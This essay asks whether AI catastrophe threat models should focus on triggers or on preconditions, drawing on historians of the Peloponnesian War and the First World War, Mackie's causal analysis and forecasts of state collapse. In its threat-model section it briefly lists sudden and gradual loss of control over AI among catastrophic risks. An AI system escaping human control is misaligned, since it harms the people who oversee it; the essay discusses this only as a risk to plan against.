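# Triggers or preconditions: what AI catastrophe threat models should target

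## What are triggers, preconditions and threat models?

People usually explain disasters by two kinds of cause, triggers and preconditions. Suppose lightning strikes a pine forest at the end of a dry summer, and by evening the whole forest is on fire. The strike is the trigger, a datable event, lasting from seconds to weeks, that starts a catastrophe. It explains why the fire began that afternoon, but not why a single strike could burn down a forest. The reasons for that are the months without rain and perhaps the years in which nobody cleared the dead wood. The dryness and the dead wood are preconditions, conditions that usually take years to build up and without which the trigger would not have led to catastrophe.

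People who try to foresee or prevent a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence have to deal with both triggers and preconditions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as the kind of harm that counts as a catastrophe. If a terrorist group released a virus it had designed with an AI system's help, the release would be the trigger. The preconditions would include the easy availability of AI systems that give such help and a health service with no spare beds. Some planners concentrate on the event and others on the conditions, a disagreement that historians of war have had in some form for about 2,400 years.

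### The grievances and the "truest cause"

The Athenian historian Thucydides wrote about the Peloponnesian War, which Athens and Sparta fought on and off for 27 years from 431 BCE. It grew out of quarrels among lesser cities. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call a dispute over the town of Epidamnus the "first trigger". Corinth regarded the town as a lost possession and sent settlers to seize it. The island of Corcyra objected and asked Athens for help. Athens feared that Corinth would capture Corcyra's large fleet and tip the naval balance, so it offered a defensive alliance, which let Corinth later complain to Sparta that Athens had broken the peace. Another quarrel, over the city of Potidaea, made matters worse.

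Thucydides sets out these grievances first, so that nobody need ever ask how the war came about. But in section 1.23 of his *History*, he says the "truest cause, though the one least openly stated" was that Athens's growing power frightened the Spartans and forced them into war (Mynott's translation, *Background to the war*, 2013).

Parmeggiani, in *The Causes of the Peloponnesian War*, argues that Thucydides was answering two different questions in the passage, rather than contrasting a false cause with a true one. The questions were how war broke out in 431 and whether it was an accident. On this reading, there would have been no war that year without the quarrels over Corcyra and Potidaea. But the war was not an accident, because Spartan fear made war unavoidable at some date.

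The second claim is much harder to support than the first, and critics have challenged it. Some deny that the war was unavoidable. Others object to what Thucydides left out. He did not inquire into the Megarian Decree, by which Athens shut the people of Megara out of its market and harbours, and the historian Karl Julius Beloch thought that the domestic troubles of Pericles, the leading Athenian politician, had a direct effect on the outbreak. In Parmeggiani's reconstruction of the account by Ephorus, a historian of the fourth century BCE, Pericles wanted a war to end attacks on himself and his friends, and he could talk the Athenians into one because Athens and Sparta were already at odds. If that is right, the war depended more on one man's position and eloquence than Thucydides allowed. The claim that it would have happened anyway needs its own evidence, because it concerns a history that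 nobody observed.

Later historians kept the distinction but drew it differently. In *Polybius Book 3.1-12*, written in the second century BCE, Polybius criticises earlier writers for saying that Hannibal's siege of Saguntum caused his war with Rome. He argues that the siege was only the beginning of the war, as Alexander's crossing into Asia was only the beginning of the war on Persia. Alexander's father Philip had planned that war long before, after concluding from two earlier Greek expeditions that the Persians would offer little resistance. Polybius looks for causes in judgements and states of mind, so his "causes" are not quite preconditions in the sense above. But he had a practical reason for studying them, because he thought a statesman who cannot trace events to their origins is no more useful than a physician who does not know what brings on an illness.

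*On the Etiology of Internal Wars* (1965), by the political scientist Harry Eckstein, advised students of revolutions and uprisings to study preconditions rather than "precipitants". The largest literature concerns the First World War, whose origins historians have debated for a century, according to Levy and Vasquez's *The Outbreak of the First World War*. Much of it relies on metaphors, such as Europe as a powder keg and the assassination at Sarajevo as the spark. Goertz and Levy point out in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005) that scholars use such metaphors constantly but almost never work out what causal claims they contain.

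### Necessary, sufficient and INUS conditions

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it. It is sufficient if the outcome must happen when the condition is present. Oxygen is necessary for a forest fire but far from sufficient.

Necessity matters to historians because it implies a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. As Goertz and Levy say, calling X necessary for Y means that without X, Y would not have happened. Calling X sufficient for Y does not imply this, because something else might also have been enough to cause Y. In practice historians hedge and write that without X the war "probably" would not have happened, which Goertz and Levy treat as a probabilistic form of the same claim.

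The lightning in the forest is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fire, since campfires also burn forests down and lightning hits wet forests without much result. Yet we still say that lightning caused this fire. The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, explains how that can be true, using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The house could have caught fire without the short-circuit, if somebody had knocked over a lighted oil stove. The short-circuit also would not have been enough if there had been nothing flammable nearby, or if there had been a sprinkler in the right spot. But the short-circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were together enough, and the other two would not have started a fire without the short-circuit. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an *i*nsufficient but *n*ecessary part of a set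 of conditions that is itself *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient.

The same analysis works for the forest. Let L stand for lightning, C for a careless campfire and P for a fallen power line. Let D stand for dry fuel, and N for the absence of any rain or fire crew that would put the fire out in time. Suppose, to keep things simple, that this forest can burn in only three ways. Then it burns if and only if

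(L and D and N) or (C and D and N) or (P and D and N).

Each bracket is sufficient by itself, no bracket is necessary, and L is an indispensable part of the bracket it belongs to. So lightning is an INUS condition of the fire. But D and N appear in every bracket, so the formula shortens to

D and N and (L or C or P).

Dry fuel is always necessary. Mackie allows for conditions like this and gives the example of yellow fever. Nobody gets the disease without the virus, but the virus alone is not sufficient because some people are immune.

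Lightning and dryness are both insufficient parts of a sufficient set, so the trigger has no special logical status. In this forest, they differ in how many substitutes each one has. A campfire could start the fire instead of lightning, but nothing can replace the dry fuel. It could easily be the other way round elsewhere. On a farm with hay, straw and leaking diesel all over the yard, and a single faulty cable as the only possible source of a spark, the trigger is the necessary condition and each kind of fuel has substitutes.

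It is also hard to single out "the" cause of an event when something else would have brought it about anyway. Mackie discusses a case in which Smith and Jones commit a crime for a criminal organisation whose head would have sent other members if they had not acted. Smith and Jones caused the crime, even though it would have happened without them, and Mackie adds that the organisation's existence might be called a deeper cause. Identifying Smith and Jones is enough for a judge deciding whom to punish, but stopping only those two would do very little to reduce crime. It is less clear what to call the cause when two sufficient causes occur together. If lightning hits a barn full of straw just as a tramp drops a burning cigarette in the same place, Mackie thinks people would hesitate to say that either one caused the fire.

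Mackie explains why people say that the lightning caused the forest fire and leave the dryness in the background. He argues that a causal claim always presupposes a "causal field", the range of cases within which one is looking for a difference. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer now, when he had not before, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, radiation cannot be the answer, because they all had it. Similarly, if the forest was dry on both Monday and Tuesday, lightning explains why it burned on Tuesday and not on Monday. If lightning also struck a wet forest across the valley, dryness explains why only the first forest burned. Mackie thinks it is in general arbitrary whether a feature counts as a possible cause or as part of the field, provided that nobody counts it as both. In some disputes about whether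 a trigger or a precondition "really" caused a disaster, the two sides are probably making different comparisons.

The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, draws a related distinction to explain behaviour. He separates triggering causes, such as the movement of a computer mouse that makes the cursor move, from structuring causes, such as the hardware and programming that give the mouse's movement that effect. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses the example of a thermostat. The temperature's fall below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater, but the structuring cause is whatever somebody did to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than to the washing machine.

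### Speed is a separate matter

"Trigger" and "precondition" describe the part a cause plays, not how quickly it arrives. The words tend to suggest that triggers are fast and preconditions slow, as they are in most of the stock examples, but a precondition such as connecting a thermostat might take only ten minutes.

A precondition can arise suddenly. A gale can flatten half a forest in one night, leaving dead timber that burns two summers later. The timber is a precondition for the fire, but the gale doesn't start it. Something similar could happen with AI. If a company publishes the weights of a very capable model (the numbers that make up the trained system and allow others to run it), it changes what every later attacker can do in a single afternoon, though the first serious attack may be years away or may never come.

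Slow processes can also cause a catastrophe without a trigger. If the water table under a forest sinks for thirty years, the trees die one after another, and there is no single day on which the forest was lost. Chin lists "sudden loss of control" over AI and "gradual loss of control" as separate catastrophic risks, and the gradual kind need not involve a trigger. A trigger can also start a catastrophe that is itself slow, as the quarrel over Epidamnus did.

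### Threat models

A threat model sets out who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. The term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, and Chin objects that it implies an attacker, which fits some AI risks poorly. The drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI chose "risk modelling" instead, but noted that the two terms are often used interchangeably. In the wider sense given above, a threat model can describe an accident or a slow drift as well as an attack.

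A threat model can start with just three parts, as in Chin's outline for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Here the event is the trigger and the hazard is one of the preconditions. Chin counts the capability as the hazard because it is dual-use, meaning that a model that is good at biology can help with medical research or with a weapon, but concedes that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective. This fits Mackie's account, because whether an analyst picks out the capable AI model or the malicious group as what makes the difference depends on which one the analyst takes for granted.

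AI companies, governments and independent researchers all write threat models. The leading companies publish safety frameworks, and Chin reports that most of these include tests of what a model can do. The companies focus on a fairly narrow set of dangers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the current area of consensus includes CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The European code names CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Chin examines six risks, including CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because the companies' capability tests are based on them. Chin adds gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk after finding that people increasingly regard them as credible too.

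Threat models affect which tests a company runs, which safeguards people choose and which research gets funded. If a company's threat model centres on someone who wants to poison people, it will test whether its AI gives useful help with poisons. If the worry is that ministries and hospitals will slowly lose the ability to work without AI, testing a single model will reveal little, and someone has to study the ministries and hospitals themselves. Against deliberate misuse, Chin lists identity checks on customers and stronger security around the model. For harms that arise from many interacting parts, regulators would have to examine the dependencies between those parts. Chin also cites one analysis that recommends making catastrophe from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, a significant research priority, and another that recommends funding work on the risks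 of much less capable software first.

No company or government can do all of this at once. A crew watching for lightning strikes isn't clearing dead wood, and people testing models for dangerous knowledge aren't preparing hospitals for an epidemic. Given limited effort, should a threat model focus on triggers or preconditions?

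## Would the First World War have come without Sarajevo?

On 28 June 1914, in Sarajevo, the Bosnian Serb student Gavrilo Princip shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife Sophie. Princip's group had received weapons from officers in Serbia, and Austria-Hungary's leaders treated the murders as grounds for attacking Serbia. Germany promised them support in early July. On 23 July Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum that its leaders expected Serbia to reject, and on 28 July it declared war. Russia mobilised its army in support of Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and on Russia's ally France, and Britain entered the war on 4 August after German troops entered Belgium. Historians call these weeks the July Crisis.

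Very few historians think that two murders are enough to explain a world war. Keiger, in *Thinking the Causes of World War I*, puts the number of books and articles on the subject at some 25,000 by 1991, and the same underlying causes recur in them. The great powers had formed two blocs, Germany and Austria-Hungary against France, Russia and (more loosely) Britain, so a quarrel between any two powers could draw in the rest. Germany was building warships against Britain, and the continental powers were enlarging their armies against one another. Their war plans favoured attack and depended on speed. Germany expected to fight on two fronts, so its Schlieffen Plan called for beating France before Russia could bring up its full strength. The political scientist Jack Levy, in a chapter of the collection edited by Goertz and Levy, explains that the plan required German troops to enter Belgium as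 part of mobilisation, so Germany could hardly mobilise without starting a war.

Schools and newspapers had also taught millions of people to see dying for their nation as a duty. Keiger notes that even the historians who stress such forces claim only that they made it easier to mobilise people once a crisis came, not that they made war inevitable. Austria-Hungary was in decline. Its allies Italy and Romania were unreliable, and several of its peoples were demanding concessions. Serbia, which hoped to acquire Bosnia, had doubled its territory and population in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913.

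### Sparks and streetcars

In Goertz and Levy's analysis, a powder-keg explanation has two necessary parts, the preconditions and the trigger, which produce the explosion only when both are present at the same time. On this account, war in 1914 required both the assassination and the alliances and war plans, without which the assassination would have remained a local crime. People who call the Europe of 1914 a powder keg usually mean that the preconditions mattered more than the trigger. The metaphor does not imply this, so they need a further argument, and the usual one is that triggers are common.

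The best-known image of interchangeable triggers comes from McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser. In February 1965, after Viet Cong guerrillas attacked an American barracks at Pleiku in South Vietnam, Bundy urged Johnson to begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam. He later admitted that he thought of "Pleikus" as streetcars. If one attack did not give him the pretext he needed, another would come along soon.

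The political scientist William Thompson, writing in Goertz and Levy's collection, thinks something similar was true of Europe in 1914. He compares it with the War of Jenkins' Ear, which Britain began against Spain in 1739, partly because Spanish coast guards had allegedly cut off Captain Jenkins' ear. Some British politicians were already looking for a chance to gain ground in the Caribbean, and Thompson finds it hard to believe that Britain would have stayed at peace if Jenkins had kept his ear.

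His argument about 1914 rests on rivalries, meaning pairs of states that regard each other as threatening competitors. He thinks five mattered most: Austria-Hungary with Russia and with Serbia, and Germany with Britain, France and Russia. The alliance between France and Russia joined the Balkan quarrels to the western ones, so a fight that began in one group was likely to spread to the other, no matter who started it. This link explains how a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia became a world war, which the assassination can't explain.

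Thompson also tried to measure how the danger grew. He averaged four indicators for the years from 1815 to 1913: how often rivals clashed, how far the great powers had sorted themselves into two blocs, how far Britain had lost its economic lead, and what share of Europe's soldiers the leading continental power had. The average stayed between 0.20 and 0.37 until 1894, was about 0.45 from 1895 to 1909, and reached 0.665 in the last four years of peace. This rise is consistent with the idea that the preconditions for war built up over time. But as Thompson acknowledges, the period contains only one world war, which is too few to establish that the indicators caused it. He concludes that without Sarajevo, something else "might have (not would have)" led to the same outcome.

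The British historian F. H. Hinsley, less carefully, thought that if the Sarajevo crisis had not brought on a great war, some other crisis would have done so before long. This is a much stronger claim than Thompson's, because it requires both that more crises were coming and that one of them would have escalated.

The historian Paul Schroeder reached a similar conclusion by asking why the peace had lasted rather than why the war began. Mulligan, in *First World War*, counts 44 years without a war between Europe's great powers before 1914, and asks why a general war did not come much earlier if the continent was so militarised. Schroeder argues in the Goertz and Levy collection that a peace this long must have had its own causes, because governments had to keep doing certain things to maintain it. In Thompson's summary of Schroeder's wider work, Russia, Austria and Prussia (later Germany)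 had mostly avoided fighting one another as long as none of them tried to destroy another or shut it out of a region where they competed. That restraint broke down after 1908-9, when Russia began trying to eliminate Austria-Hungary.

Schroeder concedes that nothing physically prevented statesmen from saving the peace in July 1914, but he argues that the necessary steps had become unthinkable to them. He compares their position to driving an old car with faulty brakes and steering down a steep mountain road without guard rails. A careful driver might reach the bottom. If the driver takes no precautions, a crash eventually becomes certain, even though nobody could predict at which bend it would happen.

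Schroeder's argument is better than Hinsley's because it lets him accept that the assassination was a fluke. It is weaker on timing, since the same governments had used diplomacy to get through a dangerous crisis during the Balkan Wars only a year earlier. If the steps that kept the peace then were unthinkable in July 1914, either they had become so very recently or Schroeder overstates how unthinkable they were.

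### The window and the catalyst

Richard Ned Lebow, the political scientist whose argument Thompson was answering, thinks the war was highly contingent. In his chapter for Goertz and Levy, he traces it to three chains of events. In Germany, the generals feared that they would soon be unable to defeat France and Russia one at a time. In Austria-Hungary, the growth of Serbia and unrest among the empire's Slavs persuaded influential people that a war might solve both problems. In Russia, defeat by Japan in 1904-5, a revolution in 1905 and a humiliating retreat over Bosnia in 1909 left leaders determined not to back down again.

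Lebow stresses that these chains were largely independent of one another. Germany's problem came from its geography and from Russian railways, which French loans had helped to pay for. Austria-Hungary's problem became acute after Italy seized Tripoli from the Ottoman Empire in 1911, despite opposition from many Italians. The attack exposed how weak the Ottomans were and encouraged Serbia, Bulgaria and Greece to go to war with them. The German and Austrian problems did not have to peak together. If they had peaked even two years apart, Lebow argues, either Austria-Hungary would have been less intent on crushing Serbia or Germany would have been less willing to encourage it.

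The result was a window of about two years in which the leaders of at least two great powers thought war might serve them better than peace. Goertz and Levy trace the window metaphor to the political scientist John Kingdon, who took it from space flight. A rocket bound for another planet has to launch while the planets are in the right positions, or wait until they are again. A window-of-opportunity explanation works like a powder-keg explanation, except that a window closes. Delaying the spark by a few years hardly matters if the powder will stay dry for decades, but it may prevent the explosion altogether if the powder will be wet in two years.

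So Lebow has to show that the window would have closed peacefully, and he has some evidence. The German general staff calculated that by 1916 or 1917 Russia's new railways and larger army would make the Schlieffen Plan unworkable. Germany would then probably have had to adopt a defensive strategy, and would have lost its reason for striking first. Franz Ferdinand intended to reduce Hungary's power when he succeeded the emperor Franz Josef, who died in 1916. That could have led to a civil war, which might have kept Austria-Hungary from attacking anyone.

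Lebow also denies that just any spark would have started the war. Bundy's streetcars were interchangeable because any attack on Americans would have served his purpose. The assassination in Sarajevo had several unusual effects, and Lebow thinks all of them were probably necessary for war. It was a challenge that Austria-Hungary's leaders felt they could not ignore without inviting more attacks. It outraged both Franz Josef and the German emperor, Wilhelm II, who had considered the archduke a friend. It may also have convinced the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, to risk a war he had previously refused to risk.

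Bethmann-Hollweg needed the support of the Social Democrats, who led the largest working-class movement in Europe. In February 1913 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned his Austrian counterpart that the German people would not support a war that Austria provoked against an apparently conciliatory opponent. After Sarajevo, Austria-Hungary had public sympathy, and once Russia mobilised, Bethmann-Hollweg could present Germany as the victim of Russian aggression. The crisis also let him and the emperor proceed by small steps. In early July they agreed only to back an ally, expecting Russia to give way as it had in 1909. By the end of the month they had persuaded themselves that Russia was to blame for the war.

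The assassination nearly failed. That morning another member of the group had thrown a bomb at the archduke's car, but it rolled off the folded roof and exploded under the car behind. Franz Ferdinand went on to the city hall and then insisted on visiting an officer whom the bomb had wounded. The plan was to drive quickly along the river by a changed route, but the leading car turned into the wrong street. The archduke's driver followed, was told to stop and reverse, and came to a halt within a few feet of Princip. The trigger for the war therefore depended on the first driver's wrong turn.

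Physicists can take the trigger for granted in a lump of uranium above a certain size, because it contains trillions of atoms and enough of them are decaying at any moment to start a chain reaction. Lebow points out that wars, by contrast, involve only a handful of governments, and that the preconditions for a war do not themselves produce the provocation. Nobody can therefore be sure that a suitable provocation will occur in time.

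He concludes that statistical tests of theories of war can mislead. If Europe had all the supposed causes of war in a peaceful year, a researcher will count that year as evidence against them, even though only a catalyst may have been missing. Thompson replies that if wars regularly follow certain conditions, catalysts must be either common or unimportant, and researchers can safely leave them out. Both recognize that the dispute depends on how easily one catalyst can replace another. If catalysts are interchangeable, researchers should focus on the underlying conditions, but if the right catalyst is rare, they should study it too. Thompson adds that he does not see how a single case could settle which was true in 1914.

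Levy accepts most of Lebow's analysis but thinks Germany's closing window made war more likely. German generals believed, as Lebow does, that their chance of victory would be gone by 1917, and Levy argues that this is why peace was so unlikely to last until then. Leaders who expect to lose their chance of victory have a reason to look for a pretext while they can still win. If so, the trigger was not independent of the preconditions in the way that lightning is independent of dry wood.

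This is a serious objection, but its evidence for a motive is stronger than its evidence for an opportunity. Germany's civilian leaders had turned down calls for war in 1905 and 1912, when their prospects of winning were better. According to Levy, they thought it essential that Russia look like the aggressor, and they waited for Russia's general mobilisation before ordering their own. He also considers their belief that Britain would at first stay neutral a necessary condition for the war. Another crisis would have had to meet all these requirements within about three years. One might have done so, especially if the generals were pressing harder each year, but a suitable pretext was much easier for Bundy to find.

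### Why 1914 and not before

Levy and Vasquez argue that anyone who explains the war by its preconditions also has to explain why earlier crises did not lead to a general war. France and Germany clashed over Morocco in 1905 and again in 1911. Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia brought it close to war with Serbia and Russia in 1908-9, and the Balkan Wars threatened to draw in the great powers in 1912-13. Levy and Vasquez observe that the opposing alliances, rivalries and aristocratic cultures that scholars blame for the war had mostly been in place for years by 1914.

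They make the same point against people who call the war "over-determined", meaning that several sets of causes could each have brought it about alone. If those causes were already present in 1911, they should have started the war then. Constant conditions cannot explain the timing, just as dryness cannot explain why a forest burned on Tuesday if it was equally dry on Monday. Such conditions can still explain why a war was possible, or why it spread so far once it had begun.

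The constant conditions could still explain the war if they made war likely in any crisis but never certain. If each crisis had carried a one-in-four chance of a general war, four in a row would still have passed peacefully about a third of the time. Europe might have been lucky four times and unlucky the fifth, with no change in between. Finding out whether anything did change requires comparing the crises.

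In *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), Levy and the historian William Mulligan compared the July Crisis with the Balkan crises of 1912-13. They used a most-similar-case comparison, in which a researcher chooses cases that are as alike as possible but turned out differently, and looks for the cause among the few differences between them. The crises all began in the same region and set Austria-Hungary against Serbia, with Russia on Serbia's side. They also came so close together that the alliances and the governments' cultures can hardly have changed much.

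Other conditions had changed too. Serbia had become far more powerful, so Austria-Hungary had more to fear from it and more reason to act soon. Governments' confidence in their allies had also changed. Germany had held Austria-Hungary back during the Balkan Wars, as Schroeder recounts in Goertz and Levy, but in July 1914 it encouraged its ally to act. Russia planned to complete its military expansion by 1917, which gave German leaders a closer or clearer deadline than they had faced in the earlier crises.

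These are all changes in the preconditions, and they took place within about two years. So far the comparison supports people who study preconditions, provided they look at recent changes and not only at long-standing features of the system. But Levy and Mulligan also argue that the trigger itself, the killing of Franz Ferdinand, removed the strongest advocate of peace in Vienna.

The archduke disliked Serbia, but he expected a war against it to bring in Russia. According to Lebow, he warned that a war between Austria-Hungary and Russia would topple one of the two ruling families, or perhaps both. He also wanted peace so that he could remake the empire after he came to the throne. He had great influence over the army and could speak directly to Wilhelm II. Princip's shots gave Austria-Hungary a reason for war and also killed the man most likely to argue against it. A trigger can therefore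 change the conditions that determine its effect, unlike the lightning in the earlier forest example, which does not make the wood any drier.

This argument is hard to test by imagining that Franz Ferdinand survived, because without his death there might have been no crisis. The historian Samuel Williamson avoids this problem, in a counterfactual that Lebow takes up, by supposing that Princip killed Oskar Potiorek instead. Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, was travelling with the archduke and belonged to the war party. Austria-Hungary would still have had a provocation, but a supporter of war would have been dead and Franz Ferdinand, its chief opponent, alive. István Tisza, the prime minister of Hungary, also opposed war in early July. He and Franz Ferdinand disliked each other and disagreed about nearly everything, so Lebow thinks their agreement on this would have carried great weight with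 the foreign minister and probably with the emperor.

The archduke's record is less consistent than this suggests. In late 1912, during the First Balkan War, the advocates of force won him over to a plan for military action. Austria-Hungary considered going to war with Serbia that December and decided against it, so the peace did not depend on Franz Ferdinand's restraint then. His opposition to war may have hardened later, and Lebow says that it developed in the course of the Balkan Wars. But a man who had changed his mind in one Balkan crisis might have changed it again in another, particularly after somebody had thrown a bomb at his car and shot the governor beside him. His death seems to have made war more likely, but it is much less certain that his survival would have prevented it.

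Schroeder identifies a further weakness in all such claims. A large imagined change to the past alters so much else that nobody can work out the consequences, while a change small enough to have clear consequences usually makes no difference to anything important. Franz Ferdinand's survival looks like a small change in July 1914 but is a very large one by 1916, when he would have been emperor. Levy also doubts that anyone can confirm a counterfactual about a system in which small causes had such large effects. Lebow himself sketched two possible histories of a Europe that avoided the war. In one, the continent grows rich and mostly democratic. In the other, it ends up in a cold war with Britain and America, with nuclear weapons on both sides.

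There would probably have been no general war in the summer of 1914 without the assassination. Lebow examines each power and finds none that was otherwise about to start a general war. Even Levy, who thinks the probability of war was already high, does not suggest that it was due that summer. Whether a similar war would have come by 1917 remains open. Levy's argument about the closing window makes it seem more likely than Lebow allows, but there is little support for Hinsley's certainty.

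The settlements of the earlier crises also made each following crisis harder to settle, even though they avoided a war between the great powers at the time. Serbia came out stronger from the Balkan Wars, which the great powers had congratulated themselves on containing. Russia gave way over Bosnia in 1909, but its leaders concluded that they could not do so again. Five years later, the German emperor and chancellor still expected Russia to give way.

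Thompson's figures partly reflect the same process. His index rose from 0.470 in 1905-9 to 0.665 in 1910-13, and about seven-tenths of that rise came from a single indicator, clashes between rivals. He gave each repeated clash between the same two states within ten years more weight than the one before, because studies of rivalries had found that repeated clashes raise the risk of war. The last stage of the apparent slow build-up of structural pressure was therefore mostly a record of crises that had passed.

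A crisis can also leave people wiser. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to Keiger, President Kennedy told his closest advisers to read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the outbreak of war in 1914, and took care to keep communication open with the Soviet leaders. Crisis management became a subject of study afterwards. But people who have just come through a crisis may not know whether they have learned to handle the danger or have only added to it. In July 1914, as Levy and Vasquez note, most observers thought the governments would manage the crisis as they had managed earlier ones.

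## Can slow-moving conditions predict the collapse of states?

Wars among all the great powers are so rare that historians of 1914 have very few other cases to compare it with. Revolutions and civil wars are much more common, so researchers can compare countries that broke down with similar countries that did not, and ask which conditions would have distinguished the two groups in advance.

Before anyone tried to predict state collapse from slow-moving conditions, historians argued over single cases, and the English Civil War was among the most disputed. Charles I ruled England without Parliament from 1629, called it again in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots, and was at war with it by August 1642. In *The Causes of the English Revolution* (1972), the historian Lawrence Stone sorted the causes by date into preconditions (1529 to 1629), "precipitants" (1629 to 1639) and triggers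 (1640 to 1642). *Tocqueville on 1789* (2006), a chapter in a volume edited by Cheryl Welch, quotes Stone's view that the preconditions made some shift of political power "almost inevitable", though it might still have come about peacefully. The precipitants made a political breakdown probable, and a run of short-term events, some of them accidental, made it certain. Stone was therefore using "triggers" to mean a chain of events over two years rather than a single event.

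### Was there a long road to civil war?

Many younger historians disliked this kind of explanation. According to the Institute of Historical Research, Conrad Russell led a generation of "revisionists", inspired by Geoffrey Elton, who harshly criticized Stone's analysis. They rejected the search for long-term causes, went back to local and parliamentary records, and stressed continuity over change. Jack Goldstone, who studies revolutions and disagrees with the revisionists, wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books (1993) that they believed there had been no revolution and that the war came chiefly from Charles's incompetent policies and infighting among the elite.

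Christianson (1976), in an article also called *The Causes of the English Revolution*, looked for a revolutionary ideology in all the works that the London bookseller George Thomason had collected before November 1642, and was shocked to find none. If opposition to the crown had been growing for a century, one would expect somebody to have published such an ideology by then.

Christianson also accused Stone of tacitly assuming that the war was inevitable. Stone's vocabulary suggests that he wanted to avoid this claim, but Christianson thought his interpretation made sense only if the claim was true. That seems too strong, because a condition can raise the chance of a war from 5% to 30%, and a later event can raise it again, without the war ever being inevitable. Stone's real problem is that he could not show whether the chance in 1629 was 5%, 30% or 90%. He picked his preconditions knowing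 that a war had followed. To estimate the chance, he would have needed other countries in the same condition, including some that stayed at peace.

Goldstone answered the revisionists by naming the conditions more exactly and measuring them. England's population had grown faster than its resources, which pushed up prices and weakened the crown's finances. More young men were competing for posts in the administration, and the towns were becoming too large for the people who governed them to manage. Goldstone combined such pressures into a "political stress indicator". By his account it peaked in the 1630s, stayed high in the 1640s and fell to very low levels by the 1680s. He concludes that Charles was not merely foolish to avoid Parliament in the 1630s, because any Parliament was likely to produce sharp conflicts. When England replaced another king in 1688-89, stress was low and the crisis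 was mild.

The comparison with 1688 is useful because that crisis did not become a breakdown. But Goldstone's indicator rose again in the 1660s, and no second civil war followed. Stone replied that the general argument was not unreasonable, but that Goldstone had given readers no idea how much weight each factor carried, or why. He called the method pseudo-scientific. Without the weights, readers could not tell whether the stress really peaked in the 1630s or whether Goldstone's choices had produced the peak.

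### Ranking countries by risk

A researcher can get around this objection by choosing the conditions first and then checking whether they predict which country will break down next. Goldstone later did this with the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) lists 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than half a million people. The episodes include civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people, genocides, collapses of central government and sharp turns from democracy towards dictatorship, so many of them were much milder than the collapse of a state.

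The researchers borrowed their method from medical research on rare diseases. For each country that became unstable, they randomly chose three countries from the same region that had stayed stable around that time. They compared all four as they had been two years before the outbreak. If an African country broke down in 1969, for example, they compared its condition in 1967 with that of three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971. After dropping countries without reliable earlier data, they had 117 outbreaks and three sets of 351 stable cases.

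Four conditions were enough to predict instability, though the researchers had expected to need a complicated model. The most important was the type of regime. Other things being equal, the odds of instability in partial democracies where rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all were about 37 times those in full autocracies. This estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 14 to 101. Odds were also about 22 times higher in countries with four or more neighbours in armed conflict. Countries with high infant mortality (at the 75th percentile) had nearly seven times the odds of those with low infant mortality (at the 25th), and state discrimination against a minority roughly doubled the odds. Measures of ethnic diversity, inequality, inflation and oil exports added nothing significant.

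Some of these conditions can change quickly. Infant mortality usually doesn't, but a country can become a partial democracy within a year or two. Goldstone and colleagues think regime type may be easier to reform than income or population. Features that hardly change, such as mountains, did not help them forecast instability in currently stable countries. This agrees with Levy and Vasquez's argument about 1914 that constant conditions cannot explain timing.

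The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the data on factions already include some low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters. The model might therefore be detecting conflicts that had already begun rather than conditions that precede them. Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding separate measures of protest and violence. The effect of regime type did not change significantly, so the overlap Vreeland identified probably does not explain most of that effect.

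With these four conditions, they correctly classified just over 80% of both the outbreaks and the stable cases. They then imagined an analyst who ranked the world's countries by risk each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the weights, and issued a warning for the riskiest fifth. The table counts each country once per year.

| | Became unstable two years later | Stayed stable | Total |
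|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (riskiest fifth) | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The analyst would have warned of 18 of the 21 outbreaks, but about 13 of every 14 warnings would have been false alarms. The model classified 81% of the stable cases correctly, but the 19% it got wrong far outnumbered the outbreaks, because there were 1,225 stable cases and instability followed in only 1.7% of all cases. For half the warnings to be correct, the analyst would have had to catch the same 18 outbreaks with only 18 false alarms, which means misclassifying about 1.5% of stable cases instead of 19%. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it affects forecasts of any rare event, including financial crises.

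The ranking still contains a lot of information. A country in the riskiest fifth had about a 7% chance of instability, about 24 times the 0.3% chance for other countries. Whether a 7% chance justifies a precaution depends on how burdensome the precaution is. It could be reasonable for a government to send more diplomats to such a country, but not to evacuate its own citizens.

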